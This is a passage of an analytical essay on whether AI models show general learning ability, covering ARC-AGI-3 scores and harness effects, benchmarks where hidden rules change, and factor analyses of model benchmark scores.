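The average person would therefore score well below 100 per cent. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline, and the squaring penalises those who needed a few more actions than the median person. Bigio and Sanders, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimate from the official logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that each game had some players who solved it the first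 time they encountered it.

### From below 1 per cent to full marks

These are the leading scores on the semi-private games in 2026, with some of the results that followed.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
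| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent. If every game had five levels, it could have earned that score by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and completing no other levels. Eight months later, models from three companies scored close to the maximum.

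ARC Prize lists these later scores without naming the harness. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 can only be the Provider Adapter result, and the other scores near 100 per cent probably come from the same kind of setup. Comparing them with the scores from March and July would therefore exaggerate how much the models themselves had improved.

### Why the harness mattered so much

In July, OpenAI's researchers could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on simple two-dimensional puzzles. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again at each turn.

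The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. People needed about 50 actions for one level of a public game, so by the end of such a level the model's history would no longer include the first grids.

OpenAI changed two settings that any customer can use. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarises the history when it grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount. The model's weights did not change. The Decoder reported that Chollet considered such settings legitimate if they were available to all users and developers had not made them for the test. He saw a possible problem of parity between companies, but thought clear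 reporting of settings and costs would address it.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the context features that each model's developer built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for both harnesses at different reasoning settings.

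| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference under the standard harness, presumably because the model there had to reconstruct its understanding from its notes repeatedly. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

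Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's top score depended on proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals could not use. The features are OpenAI's own, but ARC Prize defines the adapter as whatever context management a provider has designed, so other companies can use their own. The features preserve what the model has already worked out and contain no information about the games.

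People in ARC Prize's tests remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. In this respect, the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them, and its score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game. The standard score is a narrower test of whether Astra can learn a game when it remembers only what it decides to write down. ARC Prize thinks an artificial general intelligence should manage that too. But an office worker who kept good notes and forgot all their reasoning might also struggle, and few people would conclude that they couldn't learn.

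Outside testers can see Astra's actions and written output, but they can't check everything it carried from one action to the next, because the reasoning the adapter preserves is hidden from them.

### Signs that Astra worked out the games

A system can earn some points on ARC-AGI-3 without understanding much. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games by exploring widely and sometimes finding a solution. Leading language models scored far lower at launch, though they were tested on a larger private set of different games.

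Astra can't have reached its score through random exploration, which wastes actions. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

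The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed, but not how long it thought. A person had about 20 minutes for a game and a reason to keep moving, while a model can consider hundreds of possibilities between two actions without lowering its score. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. By Chollet's standard, Astra needed little experience of each game, but how much experience went into its training is unknown.

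Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, it wrote a plan that began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The numbers 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by colour, so the note is a short program for a device the model had just discovered. In another game, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. Other models had written such notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

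It also gave Astra a sandbox in which to write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go, and a tool that compared those predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so these runs are a poor basis for comparing Astra with people. But the model did revise an explicit description of its environment as it learned more. The theorems of Richens and his colleagues imply that a successful agent must have roughly this kind of description.

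ARC Prize picked these examples from many replays, so we cannot infer from them how often the notes were right. The scores are stronger evidence of understanding, because a model that misunderstood most of the games could not have finished nearly all the levels in so few actions.

### Whether developers prepared for the games

Someone who knows how the games work could prepare a system for them by building a harness. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100 per cent on the public games. It also hired researchers to build more general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen.

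With a harness from Duke University, in which the model writes code to search its own history, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to new ones. These two results are weak evidence for that, because neither game was among the three that the Duke researchers had worked with, and the harness evidently helped on one of them. The 97.1 per cent also shows that in March a model with better access to its own history could already master a game on which it otherwise scored 0, which fits what OpenAI found four months later.

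A harness of this kind can't explain Astra's results, since neither of ARC Prize's two harnesses contains advice about the games, but training on similar games could. The public games show the format, and a developer could generate thousands like them, much as ARC Prize believes happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI did this, and OpenAI's July article on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention training on similar games. No direct evidence has emerged either way for any of the 2026 models.

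The indirect evidence is mixed. Memorising the public games would not produce 99.9 per cent on private ones with different mechanics. But testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private games to its developer's servers, and OpenAI's models had been tested this way several times before Astra. ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak small and has reported no sign of one. It could test for leaks by running the same models on the 55 fully private games, but that would expose those games too.

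A model that does well on ARC-AGI-2 does not always do well on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, with 92.5 per cent to 90.4 per cent, but far behind it on ARC-AGI-3. If a single ability governed both tests, the rankings should agree better. The harness explains part of GPT-5.6's drop in ranking, because the model lost so much when it could not keep its reasoning. The harness is less likely to account for a score as low as Inkling's, which suggests that skill at the puzzles is a poor guide to skill at the games. Some developers may have trained for the puzzles alone, or exploring a new environment may require something the puzzles never test.

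Even a model that had practised on many similar games would still have to learn something about each private one, because it can't know what a particular key does until it presses it. In a puzzle, by contrast, everything the solver needs is visible from the start. DeepMind's AdA explored new tasks well, but apparently only within the range of its training. Astra may have the same limit, with a much broader range. If so, it does adapt to each game, and how general that ability is depends on how far from its training it still works.

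Other games offer a rough check. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have been trained on it. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, and its cards state their effects in words, so the model had much more information than a player of ARC-AGI-3 has. OpenAI also chose the example, and a selected success doesn't show how often the model fails.

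By September, ARC Prize had concluded that Astra was meaningful progress towards generalisation, a more favourable view than it had taken of reasoning models in April. It declined to call Astra generally intelligent, and it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that top scores would not prove general intelligence. Its main reservation is that the games are so orderly. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Later levels build on earlier ones, so a player is usually right to trust what it has already learned. A player that kept relying on an outdated rule could therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3.

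## Tests in which the rules change

An unannounced change, such as the firm's lower hotel limit, tests whether a system can notice that its old rule is out of date, as well as whether it can learn a new task. The system must also find the part that changed and keep the parts that still hold, such as the need for a receipt.

### A hidden rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each, a model decides 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. A case is a list of eight numbers, and the model chooses one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. Only three of the numbers, called factors, affect which action is best. The hidden rule may depend on the sum of the factors, on whether all of them meet a condition, on whether any one of them does, or on checking them in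 order of priority. The model is told these four types of rule, but not which type applies or which numbers matter.

The model can invent cases, called probes, and see the payoff of all four actions on each. It can use up to 16 probes before each batch without penalty. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes. Another number replaces one factor, a second factor's effect reverses, and the third factor stays the same. The model is told in the prompt that the rule may change, but not whether or when it will.

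In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol played a production planner. For each work order, it could leave the schedule alone, reorder jobs on the same line, authorise overtime or move the work elsewhere. In the hidden rule below, a plus means a higher number calls for stronger action.

| Number | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours remaining | + | + |
| Trend in the line's output | − | + |
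| Expected machine recovery time | + | No effect |
| Forecast machine downtime | No effect | + |

Just before the change, GPT-6 Sol named all three factors and their directions correctly. Its next set of probes included two cases that differed only in the output trend, −1 in one and +1 in the other. The higher trend raised the payoff for overtime from −0.08 to 0.12 and lowered the payoff for reordering jobs from 0.67 to 0.51. A rising trend now called for stronger action, the reverse of the old rule.

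GPT-6 Sol didn't act on this. The next batch contained an order with a trend of −10.63, which would have called for strong action under the old rule. The model moved the work elsewhere and earned −0.33, whereas reordering jobs would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode, it named the new factor correctly but still gave the old direction for the trend. Its input contained only faint evidence of the reversal. The trend can range from −16 to 16, so two probes near the extremes would probably have shown the reversal much more clearly.

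Wang and colleagues measure decisions by calibrated accuracy, which is 0 per cent for random choices and 100 per cent for always choosing the best action, with partial credit for near misses. To measure whether the model recognises the change, they ask it which factors matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. They then compare the differences between its answers with the three actual changes, in which one factor stopped mattering, another began to matter and a third reversed direction. GPT-6 Sol found two of the three changes in the production episode and reported no false ones, which gives a score of 80 per cent.

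The last three columns show how many points of calibrated accuracy each model gained or lost when they altered the test.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognised | No rule change | Past cases kept in view | Compulsory probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.25% | 63.68% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.87% | 47.56% | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.87% | 44.52% | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
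| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.73% | 25.93% | +12.9 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.10% | 9.96% | +6.1 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.59% | 10.34% | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.31% | 13.80% | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13% | 6.30% | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |

The top six models lost an average of 26.9 points on the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

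A model could have avoided much of the initial loss by repeating old probes before deciding any cases. The payoffs contain no random noise, so a different result means the rule has changed. But GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old probe per episode after the change, while Gemini repeated about ten. Within a given model, recognition of the change tended to be better in episodes with more repeats, with a correlation of 0.37. The prompt's instruction to avoid repeating the same case may partly explain the low numbers.

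### What the altered versions show

Removing the rule change raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points across all seven models in the comparison, and by 6.2 points across six of them. The two weakest models gained almost nothing because they had learned little that the change could invalidate.

GPT-6 Sol also barely gained, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to its already being close to the best it could do under a fixed rule. Yet it is one of the six models whose accuracy fell after the change and never fully recovered. It also made 99 probes per episode when the rule changed, compared with 57 when it didn't. The extra probes may have offset some of the harm, so its small gain doesn't show that the change was harmless.

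In the standard test, the software deletes each completed case from the model's input and leaves only the payoff. Keeping those cases in the input as evidence raised accuracy by 9.4 points for the same six models, or 10.3 for all seven. Wang and colleagues conclude that models use evidence better than they gather it. The result also shows how much a model loses when software removes its past work from the input, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

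Keeping the old cases in view raised recognition of the change in only two of the seven models, by less than two percentage points each. With those cases in view, Qwen3.8-27B made fewer than half as many probes and almost never repeated one. Its recognition of the change fell from 25.93 to 13.85 per cent, possibly because it relied on cases from before the change.

Compulsory probes had roughly the opposite effect. Five of the seven models got better at recognizing the change, but average accuracy hardly changed and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9 points. GPT-6 Luna went from 23 to 68 probes per episode and still made slightly worse decisions. Because the extra probes did not improve accuracy, Wang and colleagues suspect that models choose uninformative ones, although they did not measure probe quality directly.

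Models identified replaced factors much more often than reversed ones. The eight models together identified 33.5 per cent of the factors that entered or left the rule, but only 10.8 per cent of those that reversed direction. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a model gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change. In 36.3 per cent of episodes, the model described the rule in exactly the same way at the end as before the change.

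Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so their results don't show what the strongest systems can do. They also had no people attempt the task, though three people rated whether a sample of the scenarios was realistic.

### Finding a change after a warning

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. A player first explores a world with no goal or reward and can reset it at any time. The player then has to predict hidden parts of a scene, reach a target arrangement or detect a change in the rules. Each world has one task of each type, making 129 tasks in total.

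These tasks test knowledge of how the whole world works, and a player could do well at one game in that world without having it. Warrier and colleagues compare this knowledge to that of a cook who knows a kitchen well enough to guess when a covered pot will be ready, plan several recipes, and notice that someone has moved the knives to another drawer.

In the change-detection task, one of the world's rules changes partway through. The player has to identify the first moment when something happens that was impossible under the old rules. In the 17 worlds that include chance, an unlikely event doesn't prove that anything has changed. Naming the right moment, or the one just before it, earns full marks. Any earlier answer earns nothing, and a late one earns partial credit. For a change at step 20, an answer of step 40 would score about 0.71.

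Models are told in advance that a rule will change, so they only have to find the change. They don't also have to detect whether anything is wrong, as they do in AdaExploreBench. Even so, people outperformed all five models on this task and the other two.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and had 20 of them attempt each problem. Their "human" score is the 80th percentile of those attempts, so it represents a good, attentive player rather than an average one. Each model had one attempt per problem. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet (both now well out of date), received the grids as lists of colour words, while people saw pictures. Warrier and colleagues say that the models had their full history, but they told the models in the printed prompt that only the most recent states were visible, so it is unclear how much the models had to remember.

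People also explored differently from the models. They used resets in every world, while Claude never reset in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to test the effect of changing one step, and models did this far less. Some models also identified new observations that contradicted the rules they had learned but still used those rules in their predictions, especially when filling in hidden parts of a scene.

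### The same rules in new surroundings

A system can also make the opposite mistake and discard knowledge that still applies. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 20 new text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. A player gets five or ten rounds of each game and can use what it learned in earlier ones. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change each round while the rules stay the same.

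Li and colleagues measured how quickly scores rose over ten rounds of those games, and compared this with the rate in a version where every round was identical. The figures are points gained per round, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for a strong result.

| Model and harness | Identical rounds | Changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
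| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Even a good learner should do somewhat worse when the rounds differ, because a player can memorise a solution when every round is identical. The size of the drop therefore suggests how much a model relied on particular answers instead of the rule. In a game about choosing dishes that a king will accept, GPT-5 Mini kept serving whichever dish was first on the menu, even after the menu changed. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and worked out that sourness made no difference.

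GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half its rate of improvement with OpenCode, a general coding harness, but none of it with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Its average score over all 20 games was also higher with Codex (54.8) than with OpenCode (41.1). A test with only one harness could have given the wrong impression of the model.

Li and colleagues report that the best human players reached higher peak scores than any AI system. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the best student's peak averaged 84.3 across games, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. But the human figure uses only the luckiest or most skilled player of each game, while each model's figure averages its peaks over three runs. The average peak for all students was only 43.6. The models could also use code, which the students could not, so the scores don't reflect learning ability alone.

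### Software and preferences that evolve

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, study changes that build up over successive versions of the same environment. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Computer terminals.** There are 441 tasks in 89 chains, most with five versions. In one chain, the goal is always to publish a web page, but later versions change the way to deploy it, its location, the permissions or the rules about branches.
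- **Software projects.** An agent makes 493 updates in 50 chains drawn from the history of 12 real projects, where earlier changes to the code remain in force.
- **Personal preferences.** There are 505 multiple-choice questions about ten long conversations. A user might enjoy intense hiking, avoid it after an injury and later want gentle walks.

The agents averaged 39.6 per cent across the three parts, but the changes may not have caused their failures, since many of these tasks would be hard anyway. Each terminal version comes with its own instructions and stays fixed while the agent works, so an agent could solve it with no memory of earlier versions. In the software part, the testers apply the correct update after every step, whatever the agent did. Comparing an agent's score on the original version of each task with its score on equally difficult later versions would isolate the effect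 of change.

The preference questions are the most similar to the hotel-limit problem, because nobody tells the agent directly that a preference has changed. It has to infer the change from what the user asks for over hundreds of messages.

Xu and colleagues also note that memory systems that keep only the latest version of each fact can lose information that is still needed. For example, an agent that overwrites an old permission rule may lose a rule that still applies to an older release. Their add-on, EvoMem, saves the old entry, the new one, the reason for the change and the evidence. It raised average accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy over whole chains by 3.7 points.

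### Where the studies agree and differ

When exploring, people repeated their actions more than models did in AutumnBench but less in Learn2Play Bench, where the average similarity between consecutive rounds was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for AI agents. These results are compatible because the repetition served different purposes. Replaying a few steps after a reset can be part of an experiment, while replaying a whole round that scored fairly well gives up the chance to find something better. After a bad round, students in Learn2Play Bench also set a new personal best in the next round 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents. Both studies, and the weak effect of compulsory probes in AdaExploreBench, suggest that models lose more from choosing poor experiments than from running too few.

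The studies also differ on how much an agent should remember. Li and colleagues found that a full record of past rounds often worked better than rules the agent had written based on those rounds. In one run, an agent tried a single combination of two valuable gems, failed, and later followed an instruction never to try any such combination. With the full record, it could have seen how little evidence it had. But the rules of those games never change, so an old record stays true. In AdaExploreBench, half of a full record may describe a rule that no longer exists, which could explain why old cases helped most models make decisions but not recognise that the rule had changed.

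In all three studies that examined how models behaved, at least one model failed to revise its ideas. GPT-6 Sol kept the old direction for the output trend, some of the models in AutumnBench kept rules they had seen contradicted, and GPT-5 Mini kept its place on the menu. Li and colleagues also describe stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, that revised their ideas after an unexpected result. Not all language models fail in this way, then, though the games in which Opus 5 revised its ideas had fixed rules.

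### Missing ability, weak harness or lack of practice

A weak harness is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can keep the model and replace the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol's results with Codex show that a harness can account for a large loss. In AdaExploreBench, researchers could have the harness repeat a few old probes before every batch and list any payoffs that had changed. If models then recovered quickly, they had mainly lacked a routine for checking. If they still got the reversed factor wrong, the problem would be how they revise rules. The production episode suggests that revision is the problem, but it is only one case and its evidence was faint.

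Testing for lack of practice requires training a model, and Wang and colleagues provide 1,000 additional episodes for this purpose. Under either reading of AI progress, a model trained on them would probably do better on the other 256. Testing whether it also gets better at detecting changes in AutumnBench's grid worlds would help distinguish the readings, because almost everything in those worlds is different except the need to detect a change. The separate-skills reading predicts little improvement, and the shared-ability reading a clear one.

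If models lacked a general ability, they would fail all these tests, even with practice and a good harness. The published scores can't show whether they do, because AdaExploreBench, AutumnBench and Learn2Play Bench have no model in common. Running the same recent models on all three would show whether models that detect a change in one setting also detect changes in the others. AdaExploreBench also needs human scores, because without them we can't tell whether 67 per cent is a poor result.

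## Statistical studies: one general ability or several

If models that handle one kind of change well also handle the others well, their scores on different tests should be correlated. The tests of changing rules have too few models in common to check this, but for years many of the same models have been scored on several ordinary benchmarks. In almost every collection of benchmarks, models that do better on one test tend to do better on the rest, though researchers disagree about why.

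### From correlations to one dimension

Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a reading test, and 20, 40, 30 and 50 on a coding test. The models rank in nearly the same order on both tests, and the correlation between the scores is 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise exactly in step, and 0 would mean that higher scores on one test tend to come with neither higher nor lower scores on the other.

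Principal component analysis turns such correlations into dimensions. It first rescales each test so that the scores have a variance, or spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 2. It then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. Here that sum, the first component, weights both tests equally and has a variance of $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$. The second component is the difference between the two tests, with a variance of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Statisticians call these two variances eigenvalues. The first component accounts for $1.8/2$, or 90 per cent, of the variance, so a single number for each model, roughly its average score, describes most of the differences between the four.

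Krakauer analysed five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among the 19 models with a score on all five, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix was 4.50 out of a possible 5, so one dimension accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. When $K$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first eigenvalue is $1 + (K-1)r$, so a value of 4.50 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.88.

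That figure describes differences among 19 models, so it does not mean that 90 per cent of what a model can do comes from a general ability. If all 19 had equally good memories, memory would contribute nothing to the figure, however much the models relied on memory to answer.

### Spearman's factor and Thomson's overlap

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, $g$, as the cause. In his model, each standardised score is $g$ times a weight $\lambda$ for that test, plus a part specific to the test. The correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is then $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test scores.

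Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise with no general ability at all. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test $j$ uses a fraction $p_j$ of the abilities and test $k$ uses $p_k$, a fraction $p_j p_k$ will on average be common to both, and the correlation will be about

$$\frac{p_j\, p_k}{\sqrt{p_j}\sqrt{p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}.$$

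This is Spearman's formula with $\lambda_j = \sqrt{p_j}$. Two tests that each use 80 per cent of the abilities will correlate at 0.8, and the first principal component will again explain 90 per cent of the variance. These correlations therefore cannot show which account is right, however much data is collected.

For a language model, the small abilities might include following a long question, recalling a fact, keeping track of intermediate results and giving the answer in the required format. Thomson's account falls between the two readings of AI progress because the abilities are separate, but improving one would raise many scores.

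Krakauer distinguishes psychometric $g$, the statistical pattern, from psychological $g$, a capacity that produces it. The pattern is well established in people, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan and many others dispute that the capacity exists.

### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply these methods to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used factor analysis on the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each. Three factors together explained 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting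 the next word in a text).

The factors weren't independent, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain if only one ability matters. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models. Many of the 29 were also different sizes of the same product.

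Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They tried to sort 12 tests into categories from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The data instead fit a general factor accounting for about 66 per cent of the variance, alongside a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

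Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" because researchers were still debating whether models show intelligence or only achievement, meaning what has been learned rather than the capacity to work out something new. Krakauer reports that they favored achievement and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. If that is right, their general factor is closer to what Chollet calls skill than to efficiency in acquiring skill.

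Epoch AI's capabilities index assumes one dimension from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} .$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit higher should score 73 per cent. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues needed this because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

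They acknowledge that one number can't really capture what a model can do, but a single number still predicted scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The exceptions followed a pattern. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and lower than predicted on one that requires interpreting images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

Epoch AI then ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of working with software and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This component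 matches what Anthropic was known to be focusing on at the time. It also depends on a few families of closely related models, and a handful of decisions at two companies could have produced it.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | The largest of three factors |
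| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | A general factor, fitted with a smaller one |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% | First component, with missing scores estimated from similar models |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First component, complete scores only |

The difference between 33 and 90 per cent comes largely from the method. Burnell and colleagues divided the shared variance among three factors, which limits how much any one factor can explain. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, which implies that the first component in a principal component analysis of the same data would explain at least 58 per cent of the variance. The same calculation gives at least 75 per cent for Ilić and Gignac, whose tests had an average correlation of 0.73.

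The correlations also depend on the choice of tests and models. Scores on five tests of academic knowledge and problem-solving will correlate more strongly than scores on a collection that includes video and computer use. A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will produce higher correlations than a sample of models with similar ability.

Different analyses of the same data can give very different figures. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. The first principal component held 79.4 per cent of the variance. In a factor analysis with three factors, the first held 74.5 per cent of the shared variance. Keeping only one configuration of each model removed just seven configurations but raised that share to 90.2 per cent. Using ranks instead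 of scores raised it to 94.5 per cent. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two studies is therefore weak evidence that their models differ.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Comparing periods within one study avoids some of these problems. Krakauer did this with four of his benchmarks, leaving out the science test.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
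| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks all abilities rose together at first because the labs were all using larger networks and more data, then diverged as the labs began to specialise in long reasoning, code and tools. This is roughly what the separate-skills reading predicts.

The last figure can't support that conclusion. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. He also checked what chance alone would produce by shuffling the scores on each test among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real relationship between the tests. With the seven models of the third period, the first component still reached 64 per cent in one shuffle out of 20. With four models, chance would produce such figures more often.

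(His second eigenvalue for the last period, 1.88, is also too large. The eigenvalues of four tests should add up to 4, but 64 per cent of 4 is 2.56, and the two make 4.44. Probably one step of the calculation divided by the number of models and another by one less, in which case the correct value is 1.41.)

The fall from 92 to 77 per cent that he found with all five benchmarks is slightly better supported, since each of the two middle periods had seven models. Specialisation could explain the fall, but so could the tests' limits. As scores approach the maximum on an easy test, incidental flaws such as a badly worded question account for more of the remaining differences, and correlations fall even if the models' abilities haven't changed. When he instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component of the four-benchmark set never dropped below 90 per cent.

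Krakauer also argues that models gain in one area at the expense of another. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But subtraction alone would produce roughly that average. A student who is above their own average in some subjects must be below it in others, and with five equally weighted tests, this forces the correlations to average about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate science and school mathematics with programming, are more informative. They suggest that some skills develop together, but not that one group suffers when the other improves.

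### A general factor without a general ability

Krakauer checked how much of the pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove this effect, he compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date. Models that scored above expectation on one test tended to do so on the others. The average correlation was still 0.71 and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, so release date can't fully explain the pattern.

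However, models released on the same day can differ greatly in size, and a company's flagship will beat its cheapest model on most tests. Kearns examined open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance, and it correlated with the number of weights in the model. When he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

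It is unclear whether one should correct fully for size or release date. A larger network might score higher on everything because it has more general ability, and a newer one because its developers found a better way to produce that ability. Zhu makes this point about release dates, noting that the adjustment also removes real progress. The corrected correlations show what size or date can't explain, while the uncorrected ones mix a possible general ability with everything else that improved alongside it.

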